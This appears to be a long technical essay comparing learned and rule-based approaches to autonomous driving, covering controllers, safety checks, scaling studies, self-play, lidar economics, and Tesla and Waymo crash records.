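The hints helped with the small batch but did severe harm with the large one, where the car learned not to drive at all on many routes. This is close to a small-scale example of Sutton's pattern, although it comes from one simulator and one older reward. With 30 times as much experience and a still larger batch, the car trained on the simple reward scored 64. PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner, scored higher, at 73, but it is told in advance which hazard is coming.

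Traffic law differs from the kind of knowledge Sutton warns about. The chess and Go programs in his examples had the rules of the game built in, and he doesn't object to that. The meaning of a stop sign is more like the rule for how a knight moves than advice on when to move it. A car that practises only with copies of itself has no reason to invent this convention, so people have to supply it through code, a reward or demonstrations. But drivers sometimes have to break traffic rules, for instance by crossing a solid line to get around a crashed lorry. CaRL's reward allows for this by penalising some violations without ruling them out.

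### PID and LQR controllers

Systems that researchers call end-to-end often leave the last step to a classical controller. BevAD's network outputs a path and a speed, and two PID controllers convert these into steering and acceleration, as Holtz and colleagues describe. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative, after the three terms in its formula:

command = Kₚ × e + Kᵢ × ∫e dt + K_d × de/dt

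For steering, e can be the car's distance from the planned path. The proportional term steers harder the further the car is from the path. The integral term builds up while an error persists, so it can counter a steady crosswind. The derivative term reduces the steering as the car returns to the path. Suppose the car is 0.4 metres to the right of its path and returning at 0.2 metres per second, and the integral of its error is 0.5. With proportional, integral and derivative gains of 0.1, 0.02 and 0.1, the command is 0.04 + 0.01 − 0.02 = 0.03 radians, or about 1.7 degrees to the left.

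The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which nuPlan uses, derives its gains from a model of the car. It minimises

J = Σ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu)

where x lists the car's errors in position, direction and speed, u lists the commands, and engineers use Q and R to set how much errors and abrupt commands cost. If the car's motion is linear, the best command is always a fixed multiple of the current errors. In the simplest case, x is a single error and each command u changes it to x + u. If errors and commands cost the same, the controller removes about 62% of the error at each step. If commands cost ten times as much, it removes about 27%.

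A turning car's motion isn't linear, so LQR's answer is approximate. Iterative LQR (iLQR) simulates that answer, fits a new linear model around the simulated path and solves the problem again, repeating until the plan stops improving.

The choice of controller can matter as much as the choice of network. When Ghosh and colleagues switched their learned planner, LAD, from LQR to iLQR without changing the network, its Val14 score rose from 78.4 to 82.5. That gain amounts to most of the gap between LAD and the best purely learned planner in their comparison. They also cite earlier work in which replayed human driving lost about 3 points under the standard controller.

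Imitation training treats the plan as exactly what the car will do, so the network never learns to allow for a controller that follows it imperfectly. PDM-Closed simulates the controller before choosing a plan. Some of its lead over imitation learners may therefore come from predicting how the car will respond rather than from driving rules.

On the checklist, a controller adds no measurement and can limit the car's performance only when it can't follow a good plan. Developers can also do without a separate controller. CaRL's network outputs driving commands directly and still scored 90.6 on Val14. TerraZero scored higher with the standard LQR controller, so keeping this classical method evidently does little harm.

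### Checks on a learned plan

Waymo also keeps hand-written limits in a separate validation layer on the car, which checks every path the main system proposes against physical constraints and traffic laws. If a path breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as what Waymo calls a "hard backstop". Part of the layer is itself learned rather than hand-written.

Some of these checks need little from perception. A car that takes a bend with a radius of 30 metres at 15 metres per second has a sideways acceleration of v²/r = 7.5 metres per second squared. If the limit is 4, a program can reject the plan without any data on other traffic. It can guarantee that no approved plan exceeds the limit, although the limit may be too high on ice.

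A guarantee against collisions also requires assuming that the object list is complete and that errors in position and predicted movement are limited. Suppose the check requires a gap of 1 metre to every pedestrian on the list. If the listed positions are wrong by at most 0.3 metres and the predicted movements by at most 0.5, the real gap will be at least 0.2 metres. The check can't guarantee any gap to a pedestrian who is missing from the list.

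Such omissions can undo most of the check's benefit. Suppose the main system proposes a dangerous path once every 10,000 hours and the check stops 99% of them, so one gets through every million hours. If a fifth of the dangerous paths come from a road user missing from a list that the planner and the check share, the check can't stop those. Even if it still stops 99% of the rest, one gets through about every 48,000 hours. Waymo calls its layer independent but doesn't specify whether the layer processes the sensor data separately from the main system.

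Le Large and colleagues used simulation to measure the effect of a much simpler check. It rejects any proposal that would cause a collision within two seconds, assuming that other road users keep their speed and direction. If it rejects both planners' proposals, the car brakes hard. The check reduced the number of collisions Mosaic caused in the 1,118 Val14 scenes from 40 to 16. The researchers attributed 12 of the 16 to faults in the benchmark, such as scenes that start just before an unavoidable crash. The other four came from the check's crude forecast and from noise in the perception data. The car had to brake hard in only 0.12% of time steps, because when one planner proposed something dangerous, the other usually had a safe alternative.

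nuPlan's nearly perfect perception makes such a check look better than it would on a road. Shu and colleagues tried one on a system that had to rely on its cameras. They added simple safeguards to the camera-only planner, including one that replaces any path leaving the road on the planner's own map. On the 3,625 validation scenes, the number with a crash or road exit fell only from 103 to 90, and the average score fell slightly because the car was slower to set off. The same safeguards did much better on the competition's hidden test scenes, where the distance between incidents rose from 0.83 to 1.96 kilometres.

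The road check had little effect on most of the validation failures because the map it used was wrong in the same places as the plan. The planner's map also has no category for cyclists, so a check that uses only that map will accept a path that runs through a cyclist.

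## Data, computation and the cost of sensors

Most of the experiments so far tested driving systems at one size, but Sutton's claim is about how methods improve as computation grows. Several groups have now trained the same kind of system many times, with more data and larger networks, and measured how fast it improves. This rate of improvement also matters for the sensor dispute, because the best argument for leaving lidar off a car depends on how much extra data helps.

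### What a power law predicts

In many areas of machine learning, error falls roughly as a power of the amount of training data, D:

error = a × D^(−b)

The exponent b sets how fast error falls as data grows. If b is 0.3, ten times as much data halves the error, because 10^(−0.3) is about 0.5. A system that makes 8 mistakes per 1,000 miles after training on 1,000 hours of driving would make 4 after 10,000 hours, 2 after 100,000 and 1 after a million. If b is 0.1, the same thousandfold increase in data only reduces the mistakes from 8 to 4. Under such a law, error keeps falling as data is added, but each halving takes far more data than the one before.

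Measured curves often flatten, so researchers add a floor, F:

error = F + a × D^(−b)

With a floor of 1 mistake and b at 0.3, the same system would go from 8 mistakes to 4.5, 2.8 and 1.9, since more data reduces only the mistakes above the floor. A fitted floor can have several causes, which one curve for one system can't separate. The sensors may miss information, the network may be too small to use what they supply, and other road users may do things that nobody could predict.

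### Waymo's scaling study

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo trained 84 networks, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, for *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025). The data came from 5.6 million miles, or roughly 450,000 to 500,000 hours, of driving by the company's safety drivers. Each network received five seconds of traffic and predicted the next 11 seconds for eight road users at once. It predicted their motion one small movement at a time, much as a language model predicts words.

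Prediction error fell roughly as a power of the computation used in training, which varied more than a hundredfold. The researchers also found that, to make the best use of more computation, the number of parameters should grow as computation to the power 0.63 and the number of training examples as computation to the power 0.44. With 100 times the computation, that means a network 18 times as large, trained on 7.6 times as many examples. They summarize this by saying that the best model size grows about 1.5 times as fast as the data.

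For a given amount of computation, the best driving network was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, so it needed far more data relative to its size. The researchers suspect that this is partly because recorded driving is mostly uneventful, such as going straight. Small networks suit a car's limited computer, which can use any spare computing power to generate more possible futures from the same network. This made small networks competitive with larger ones, up to a point.

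These networks took as input the past positions, speeds and sizes of road users, the shape of the road as line segments, and the states of traffic lights. Waymo's perception software had run before the experiment began, so the networks never processed camera images or lidar points. The study therefore covers forecasting and planning, and can't show whether lidar changes the rate of improvement. Its results also challenge the view that the Bitter Lesson rules out object lists, because networks that received little else kept improving with scale.

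The list may still limit them. A power law with a floor fitted the results much better than one without, and Baniodeh and colleagues name three likely causes of the floor: the basic set of perception features, the limited amount of data, and the heavy overlap between training examples.

They then tested whether better prediction led to better driving. After brief extra training to follow a route, each network drove 30-second scenes in simulation. A scene counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures clearly fell as training computation rose, again towards a floor, but the range of computation was too small to establish a power law for this measure.

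### Scaling up a camera-only driver

Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment at Nvidia, described in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, with a network that predicts a path directly from camera images. They trained it on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving and measured how far its predicted position was from the human driver's after three seconds.

Going from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced that error only from 93.6 to 91.2 centimetres. With the error at 16 hours set to 1, the fitted curve is

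error = 0.543 + 1.358 × D^(−0.396)

where D is in hours. At 8,192 hours this gives 0.581, of which 0.543 is the floor, so unlimited data would reduce the error by less than 7%. Naumann and colleagues estimate that a 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, 3% about 29,000 and 5% about 273,000. Even those figures may be too hopeful. When they fitted a curve to the smaller data sets, it predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach the accuracy that in fact took 8,192.

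Much of that floor was due to the size of the image network rather than a lack of information from the cameras, as Elluswamy would expect. When the researchers replaced the network with one about twice as large, it needed only around 3,000 hours to match the smaller network's result at 8,192.

The same study comes closest to testing whether sensors affect scaling. The researchers compared one forward camera with three cameras on up to 1,024 hours of data and found about the same average error. But lane keeping made up 92% of the data. In the other 8%, the extra cameras reduced the error in turns and lane changes by 4 to 5% in the 512-hour version. The researchers published that breakdown for only one amount of data, so we can't tell whether the advantage would grow or shrink with more. None of these scaling studies trained the same driving model with and without lidar on growing amounts of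 data, which is the experiment most needed to settle the dispute.

### Why closed-loop gains levelled off

When Naumann and colleagues tested their networks by having them drive in a simulator, most of the benefit of scale disappeared. On two quiet motorway routes, the average distance the car travelled before leaving the road increased with training data up to 256 hours, then levelled off at about 1 kilometre. Using a larger planner or altering the training images did not increase the distance further.

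Suppose, for example, that the network steers a tenth of a degree too far to the right. Over three seconds at 30 metres per second, the car drifts 16 centimetres, which barely affects an open-loop error of 90 centimetres. Over a kilometre, it drifts 1.75 metres and leaves its lane unless the network corrects its course. This is the usual weakness of imitation learning, and more hours of recording mostly add driving in the middle of the lane, with few examples of recovering from a drift.

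The simulator may share the blame, since the networks had learned from real images and then had to drive on artificial ones.

Holtz and colleagues avoided that mismatch by training and testing BevAD in the same simulator. They also shifted the camera positions at random during training, so the network learned to recover when it was slightly off course. BevAD's success rate rose each time they roughly doubled the data. A version that outputs a single best path improved more slowly after about 8,000 training scenes. A diffusion version, which starts from random numbers and refines them into one plausible path, kept improving up to the largest data set. With 8,000 extra scenes, its success rate rose from 55% to 73%.

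The difference makes sense if there are several good ways to drive. If half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the single path with the smallest average error runs straight into it. More demonstrations of both kinds don't fix this, but a diffusion planner can produce a path on one side.

So the levelling-off in closed-loop tests looks more like a fault of plain imitation than a limit on learning to drive. This supports Sutton's argument, although BevAD's demonstrations came from a rule-based program and every test scene had a staged hazard.

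### Learning to drive by self-play

Self-play removes the need for recordings of good driving. Copies of a network practise in traffic with each other, so the traffic improves as the network does. The amount of experience depends on computation rather than on how many cars a company has sold, so self-play is much closer to Sutton's Go example than copying human drivers is.

Gigaflow is the best-known case. In 2025, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reported more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which a car crashed or left the road. Sisask and colleagues tried to reproduce the approach with other software, for eventual use in the Estonian city of Tartu, but did not reach that level.

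The figure also needs context because, as *TerraZero* points out, Gigaflow trained only on artificial maps where every road user moved according to the same dynamics. *Pictura* (2026) adds that its drivers receive exact information about the scene that "very few to no on-board sensors can supply". A network trained only with copies of itself may also not drive like a person, and *SPACeR* (2025) warns that such drivers can behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with humans.

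Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, extended the method to a driver that uses camera images:

1. A small network learns by self-play for 25 billion steps, with exact positions as input. Its reward combines terms for collisions, leaving the road, comfort and so on. The weights vary at random, so some copies drive cautiously and others aggressively.
2. A larger network then drives every car in a simulator that draws road users as boxes, lanes as flat strips and traffic lights as small spheres. At each point the small network demonstrates what it would do from there, and the larger one learns to copy it.
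3. The researchers pair real photographs with box drawings of the same scenes. They retrain only the layers that process images, until a photograph produces nearly the same internal numbers as its drawing.

The second step deals with the drifting problem. The larger network does the driving, so it gets demonstrations for the awkward positions its own mistakes lead to. In the box simulator, plain imitation stopped improving after about 100 million steps, while this method kept improving.

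The self-play driver also worked on images of real streets. In a simulator built from real recordings, it scored 33.2, against 20.7 for the same network trained on human driving. With a stronger design that chooses among 64 possible paths, the scores were closer, at 38.5 for self-play and 35.7 for human training. In the hardest scenes, the human-trained version of that design did better, scoring 32.5 against 21.6. Rowe and colleagues attribute this to it driving fast enough to escape aggressive traffic, and note that it also hit things at more than twice the speed of the self-play version.

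People still write the reward for such a system and decide what its simulator contains. This one has no debris, weather or changing light, so a driver trained in it can't learn to slow down for fog. The starting scenes come from 335,000 recorded clips of real traffic, and the pedestrians and cyclists replay their recorded movements. Javed's question about how many engineers it took to build the simulator applies here too.

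The approach uses real camera data only at the third step, to connect images to behaviour the network has already learned. If it keeps improving, a company will need its fleet less for examples of good driving and more for images to train the car's perception.

### The economic case against lidar

Baniodeh and colleagues' finding that driving needs a lot of data strengthens the Bitter Lesson case against lidar. According to this argument, cars without lidar are cheaper, so more of them can be on the road, collecting more miles of data to train a better network. Even if lidar readings are useful, the better network's advantage eventually outweighs whatever they would have added.

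Top-of-the-range lidar used to be too expensive for a family car. In 2017 John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said that a single unit had cost about $75,000 in 2009 and that Waymo had since cut the cost by more than 90%. In late 2024 Hesai said it would sell its next model for less than $200. That model is for ordinary cars, whereas robotaxis carry several lidars, some of them with longer range.

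Tesla delivered 1.75 million cars in the year to June 2026. Fitting each with one $200 lidar would have cost $350 million, or $1.75 billion if wiring, cleaning and extra computing brought the total to $1,000 a car. That is still a good reason for a carmaker to hesitate, but the cost no longer restricts lidar to research vehicles and rules it out for mass-market cars.

A robotaxi spreads the cost over many more miles. Waymo has about 4,000 cars (Dimauro, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, 2026) and adds about 50 million miles a quarter (El Español, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*, 2026), or around 50,000 miles per car per year. If a car carries $10,000 of lidar and lasts five years, the lidar costs 4 cents a mile. Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, so lidar prices don't seem to be limiting its growth.

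Tesla's advantage is plain in the next two steps. Tesla (2026) reported 9.7 million cars delivered in total by the end of June, and 1.48 million active FSD subscriptions. FSD passed 10 billion miles in May, according to Sina Auto's *特斯拉FSD行驶里程破百亿英里,达到马斯克无监督自动驾驶所需数据里程碑* (2026). Tesla reported more than 27.5 billion kilometres driven with its driver assistance by November, according to Sina Auto's *特斯拉：截至2026年11月，特斯拉辅助驾驶已陪伴全球车主行驶超275亿公里* (2026). Waymo (2026) reports a total of 270 million miles.

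| | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 1.48 million with active FSD subscriptions | About 4,000 |
| Total distance | Over 17 billion miles | 270 million miles |
| Recent rate | About 29 million miles a day (April 2026) | About 550,000 miles a day |
| Who is responsible | A human driver, almost always | The system |

Tesla's customers drive as far in less than two days as Waymo's fleet does in a quarter. It is unclear how much of this lead comes from leaving out lidar, because Tesla was already selling cars in large numbers when its rivals were running small test fleets, and some Chinese carmakers now fit lidar to fairly cheap models.

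### When more data outweighs a better sensor

The last step, from more miles to a better car, depends on the floors. The earlier example of crossing error curves gave both systems equal data, but here the cheaper cars collect more. Suppose camera cars have a floor of 0.5 serious mistakes per million miles and lidar cars a floor of 0.2. Both improve with an exponent of 0.4, close to Naumann and colleagues' figure, but the camera fleet has 60 times as much data. At the start, the lidar fleet makes 2 mistakes per million miles above its floor. Since 60^(−0.4) is 0.19, the camera fleet makes 0.39 above its own. The table shows what happens as both fleets' data grow by the same factor.

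| Growth in both fleets' data | Camera cars | Cars with lidar |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 2.20 |
| 10 times | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 100 times | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 times | 0.52 | 0.33 |

The camera cars start well ahead, but the lead changes hands after growth of about 67 times. In general, if r is the lidar fleet's error above its floor and the camera fleet has k times as much data, the camera cars are better as long as

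difference between the floors < r × (1 − k^(−b))

The right-hand side can never exceed r, so no amount of extra camera data can close the gap once the lidar cars' error falls below the camera cars' floor. Here, that takes growth of about 115 times.

If Elluswamy is right and the floors are equal, the left-hand side is zero and the larger fleet stays ahead permanently. With both floors at 0.2, the last row would show 0.22 for the camera cars and still 0.33 for the cars with lidar.

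These numbers are invented, apart from the exponent and the rough ratio of data. The exponent comes from errors in predicted paths, which may fall at a different rate from crashes. Nobody has published the two floors for a real fleet. An apparent floor can also drop when developers change only the network, as happened with Naumann and colleagues' larger network.

### What the mileage figures leave out

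Critics of Tesla's argument often point out that most miles are uneventful. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an earlier scaling study in which adding rare situations helped more than adding driving at random. But this affects both companies. If a useful event happens once in a million miles, Tesla's customers meet about 29 a day and Waymo's cars about one every two days, the same ratio as their daily mileage. The objection is a good reason not to quote 17 billion miles as if the network learned something from each one, but a large fleet that can pick out the useful events still has an advantage.

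A better reply is that a car can also learn from the drivers around it. Baniodeh and colleagues trained networks only on the movements of road users around Waymo's cars, then tested them on predicting the movements of the Waymo cars themselves. Ten miles of observed driving were about as useful for training as two or three miles driven by the Waymo cars. All the data came from Waymo's own vehicles, so observed miles may be less useful in other recordings. But a car in heavy traffic records many drivers at once, and it needs accurate positions and speeds to learn from them. Good sensors could therefore provide more training data per mile, which would offset part of the difference in fleet size.

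Tesla's miles also differ in kind from Waymo's because a person is supervising the car. When that person takes over, the recording shows how to correct a situation that the network's own driving created, which is useful for training because ordinary recordings lack such corrections. But it doesn't show what would have happened without the takeover. Some takeovers prevent a crash and others only reflect a nervous driver, so developers have to guess which is which or replay the scene in simulation. In a driverless car, no driver takes over, so the recordings include the car's own recoveries as well as its failures.

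Supervised miles have not led to driverless miles at any fixed rate. Musk had said that Tesla needed about 10 billion miles of real driving for safe unsupervised operation, and the fleet reached that figure in May 2026. Dow (2026) reported in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* that Tesla's robotaxis had reached 1 million unsupervised miles by early September. In December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that this may include supervised driving. Waymo, whose total includes only driverless miles, calls several kinds of sensor "indispensable".

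### Lidar on the training cars only

A company can also get part of lidar's benefit without putting lidar in the cars it sells. It can mount lidars on a few survey vehicles and train its camera network to match the distances they measure. A lidar that measures a million points a second produces nearly 29 billion of these distance labels in an eight-hour shift.

Tesla appears to do this on a modest scale. The lidar maker Luminar named Tesla as its largest lidar customer in the first quarter of 2024, with sales to Tesla of about $2 million.

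Using lidar only to label training data is close to ideal for the economic argument, because the cost of the lidars doesn't grow with the number of cars sold. Software can produce some of the same labels without lidar by triangulating from a moving camera, but direct measurement is more useful for moving objects.

The labels still can't reduce the network's error below the limit set by what the cameras capture. If glare completely hides a pedestrian from the cameras, the network can at best learn that glare sometimes hides pedestrians and that it should slow down. A lidar on the customer's car would have measured where this pedestrian was.

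## Tesla, Waymo and the firms that combine their choices

Waymo and Tesla now describe their software in similar terms, but Waymo's cars use lidar, radar and detailed maps, and Tesla's don't. Other companies train similar systems with lidar, without it, or in both configurations. All of them are gathering experience on public roads, and both sides cite their own records as proof that they chose the right sensors.

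### Waymo's system

Waymo builds its driving software around one large model with three main parts. The first, the sensor-fusion encoder, combines camera, lidar and radar readings over time. It outputs detected objects, labels and learned numerical representations, and it supports fast reactions.

The second is a vision-language model, a network that processes images and text. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, and then on its own driving data. In Waymo's example, a burning vehicle is ahead but the lane beside it is clear. Geometry alone would favor driving past, but the language model can prompt the car to turn around or take another route. Waymo mentions only camera data as this model's sensor input, so the part meant for the strangest situations apparently doesn't use lidar. But Waymo says such models are too slow for real-time control and poor at judging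 space, so its output serves only as hints.

The third part, the world decoder, uses the output of the other two to predict what road users will do, draw a detailed map and generate the car's path. It also produces signals that help the separate validation layer check that path.

The full model is too big for a car's computer, so Waymo first trains a large "teacher" model, then trains a smaller "student" model to copy it, a method known as distillation. Suppose a recording shows a cyclist riding straight on. From the recording alone, the student learns only that this happened. A teacher might assign a 70% chance to going straight on, 25% to turning left and 5% to stopping, and the student can learn from all three numbers. Distillation lets Waymo use far more computation in training than the car could supply, which is in the spirit of Sutton's essay.

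Waymo also trains one teacher-student pair to simulate traffic and sensor data and another, called the critic, to detect poor driving. When the critic flags a mistake by a real car, Waymo generates a better manoeuvre for that situation, trains the driver on it and tests the result in simulation.

### Tesla's system

Tesla feeds all its inputs into a single network that outputs steering and acceleration. In June 2026, Elluswamy listed those inputs as camera video, maps and navigation, audio, the car's own motion and written prompts. So Tesla still uses maps, though not HD maps.

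The same network can also reason in words. In one of Elluswamy's clips, cones block the road, and the network reasons that the car can't go straight on and has to change its route. In 2025 he said the network should reason at length only when necessary, because doing so for every decision would take too long.

Each car has two of Tesla's chips, with separate power supplies and sensor connections. Each runs a copy of the network, the copies cross-check each other, and either chip can drive the car if the other fails. This protects well against broken hardware but probably less well against errors of perception, since two copies of a network that receive the same images will tend to make the same mistakes. In his talks, Elluswamy doesn't mention a separate program like Waymo's that checks each plan against fixed limits.

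Tesla trains its simulator on the same recordings as its driving model. The driving model turns video into actions, while the simulator takes past video and an action and generates the next video. Recordings of bad driving are useful for the simulator too, because it only has to learn what follows from an action. Engineers also use the simulator to replay old failures. In one, the car had passed too close to someone walking a dog at night, and in the replay newer software gave them more room.

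Elluswamy said Tesla had trained the first version it released in China without any Chinese data. This shows an advantage of not needing a detailed survey of each city first. Drivers there supervise the car, so it isn't evidence about driverless operation.

### Where the two companies agree

The table marks each of the main choices as an input, an assumption or a check on mistakes.

| Design choice | Waymo | Tesla | Role |
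|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Yes | Seven or eight | Input |
| Lidar and radar | Both | Neither for driving; lidar on some training vehicles | Input |
| Stored map | HD map | Ordinary maps and navigation | Input, or an assumption if the car can't overrule it |
| Objects and lanes | Used while driving, alongside learned numbers | Extra outputs for training and debugging | Assumption |
| Reasoning in words | Separate model trained with Gemini | Same network, when needed | Assumption that data can override |
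| Goals for practice in simulation | Chosen by people | Chosen by people | Assumption |
| Checking the driving | Separate validation layer | Two copies of the network compare results | Check |
| Remote staff | Advise the car | Can also drive it | Check |

Both companies use driving errors to adjust the whole network, have their systems practise in learned simulators and reserve slow reasoning for unusual scenes. Waymo describes its own history much as Sutton might. It calls its early collection of specialised modules "modular spaghetti" and says that larger models let the data, "rather than brittle human priors", determine what matters.

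Waymo hasn't fully adopted Tesla's design, though. Thirumalai told Axios that the company had tried purely end-to-end systems and found they couldn't meet its safety bar at its operating scale. He gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how far short those systems fell or whether newer networks would also fail.

Most of the remaining differences in the table concern inputs and checks. The companies now agree more about how much of the system should be learned, which is the question Sutton wrote about, but they disagree about sensors as much as ever.

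### Learned driving with and without lidar

Axios names Wayve and Waabi alongside Tesla as developers of end-to-end systems, but neither has adopted Tesla's position on sensors. Waabi's self-driving lorries carry lidar. Wayve, a London company that became known for software that learned to drive from camera images, now supplies software for cars with several sets of sensors.

The systems below all rely mainly on end-to-end learning. The dates show when each system was announced or launched, and carmakers often change sensors between models.

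| System | Date | Lidar | Other main sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan ProPilot with Wayve's software, due in fiscal 2027 | 2025 | One | 11 cameras, five radars |
| Nvidia Hyperion 10, a design for driverless cars | October 2025 | One | 14 cameras, nine radars |
| Mercedes CLA with Nvidia's software, supervised | 2025–26 | None | 10 cameras, five radars |
| Li Auto i8, supervised | July 2025 | One | Cameras, radar |
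| Xiaomi YU7, supervised | June 2025 | One | 11 cameras, radar |
| Xpeng P7+, supervised | November 2024 | None | Cameras, radar |

Nvidia includes lidar in its design for driverless cars but not in the Mercedes, which a human driver supervises. This is reasonable if lidar matters mainly for rare failures that the human could otherwise catch. In the Mercedes, Nvidia also runs a conventional safety program in parallel with the learned driver, combining Tesla's kind of learning with something like Waymo's check.

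Xpeng, by contrast, sold cars with lidar before dropping the sensor, and in November 2025 it said its planned robotaxis would use neither lidar nor HD maps. Li Auto and Xiaomi kept lidar in their consumer cars while moving to learned driving. They seem to have treated whether to use lidar and whether to use learned driving as separate questions, which suggests that following the Bitter Lesson doesn't require giving up lidar.

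None of this shows which choice makes a safer car. Even Xpeng's switch isn't a clean before-and-after test, because the company changed its software at the same time.

### Driverless miles

On 27 October 2026, Musk replied to a chart of driverless miles in Austin by writing that the race with Waymo "was never a real contest" (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). The chart came from Robotaxi Tracker, a community project that uses the companies' own figures.

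| | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Austin, miles per week | 438,000 (week to 18 October) | 406,000 (average, April–June) |
| All cities, miles per week | 558,000 (best week so far) | 3.90 million (average, April–June) |

Waymo publishes its mileage about three months after each quarter ends, so the chart compares Tesla's best week with Waymo's spring average and doesn't show who was ahead in Austin in October. Nationally, Waymo was driving about seven times as far as Tesla.

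Tesla is growing, though. In July, the company reported only 380,000 unsupervised miles in total. In August, Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving* noted that by some counts Tesla's fleet had shrunk. By mid-October, Tesla was driving more than its July total in a single week in Austin. Kothari puts its robotaxi fleet at over 1,300 vehicles in early December, including the Cybercab, a purpose-built two-seater. The Cybercab was then operating in Austin and Dallas and was due to start in Miami on 10 December.

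Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles up to June come from five areas. Phoenix accounts for 92 million, the San Francisco Bay Area for 82 million, Los Angeles for 67 million, Austin for 21 million and Atlanta for 9 million. By August, Waymo was providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week.

### Waymo's crashes compared with human drivers'

For its safety figures, Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires of companies operating automated cars. It estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance, using police records and mileage from the same counties. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The totals below are calculated from Waymo's published rates and differences.

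| Crashes up to June 2026 | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

These counts include crashes that other drivers caused. About 32% of injury crashes aren't reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human figure in the injury row to allow for them. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo doesn't correct the other two rows for underreporting.

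Three serious crashes are too few to measure the reduction precisely. If the true average were three or four, chance alone could easily produce anywhere from one to eight, so the 95% reduction might be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to test for a difference in deaths alone.

Waymo's researchers published an earlier version of this analysis, covering 56.7 million miles, in a peer-reviewed journal. Waymo reports that the earlier version found 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. But in February, Fortune (2026) quoted David Zipper of MIT as writing that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than a human-driven one.

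Independent evidence followed in July from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. For *Rise of the machines*, a study submitted to a journal, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read reports of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each one. They found that 22% met that standard, and 64 of those involved driverless Waymos, which had covered about 50 million miles. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), their rate of such crashes is 68% below that of human drivers, and their rate of injury crashes is 81% lower.

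The results varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven little. Waymo itself reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The two analyses count different crashes, but their benchmarks probably also contribute to the gap. Teoh and colleagues used rates for whole urban areas, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the busy districts where it drives most and where people crash more often.

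### What lidar might have contributed

Waymo's strong safety record comes from comparing its cars with human drivers, so it doesn't show whether cars with lidar are safer than cars with only cameras. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had about 404. It had 2 single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with 72 for human drivers. Many human crashes of these kinds come from speeding, drunk driving or inattention, which a computer with adequate cameras could also avoid. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 for Waymo and 169 for human drivers. Many of these were probably other drivers hitting a Waymo from behind, which lidar can do little to prevent.

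A crash involving another company's car shows that lidar is not enough. In 2018, an Uber test car with lidar killed a pedestrian in Arizona. US crash investigators found that its sensors had detected her more than five seconds before impact. But the software kept reclassifying her among hand-designed categories such as vehicle, bicycle and other object. It discarded her earlier track each time, so it never predicted her path correctly.

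Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, also used lidar. One of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Teoh and colleagues say that this crash and Uber's were enough to shut down the two companies' programmes.

### Tesla's robotaxi crashes

One early report, EVXL's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026), counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, all with a safety monitor on board. It compared this with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers, which makes Tesla's crash rate look almost nine times as high.

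Two mismatches account for much of that gap. First, the human figure counts each crash once, even though most crashes involve two or more vehicles, while a fleet's record counts every crash that one of its vehicles is in. The fair human figure is therefore the number of *vehicles* in crashes, which Waymo gives as 3.3 per million miles nationally, or one every 300,000 miles. Second, companies have to report bumps that no private driver would. If only 22% of Tesla's crashes were serious enough for a police report, as Teoh and colleagues found for other companies, that would leave about three crashes, or one every 260,000 miles. Tesla's cars would then crash only slightly more often than average drivers. The real share is probably higher than 22%, because NHTSA raised its reporting threshold in June 2025, just as Tesla's service was starting.

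The most detailed count since then uses NHTSA's data, though it comes from a newsletter that is very critical of Tesla. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counts 43 robotaxi crashes from July 2025 to September 2026. Twenty-four involved driverless cars, which had covered nearly 2 million miles by the end of that period. Motorhead mentions one driverless crash that put someone in hospital.

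Tesla's one injury crash in 2 million miles is a rate of 0.5 per million. Waymo's rate in Austin is 0.52, and Waymo estimates the human rate there at 3.25. But with a single crash, Tesla's true rate could plausibly be anything from almost zero to 2.8 per million. So its driverless cars probably injure people less often than human drivers do, despite the newsletter's title, but they could be as safe as Waymo's or have five times the injury crash rate. The comparison is rough because Tesla also drives in other cities and perhaps in different parts of Austin.

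Tesla published its first driverless safety report in October. According to an automatically generated summary by DoNews (*特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告*, 2026), Tesla claims no injuries and no airbag deployments in the 4.99 million kilometres (3.1 million miles) driven up to 18 October. That conflicts with the crash Motorhead found, unless Tesla left some crashes out or classified them differently.

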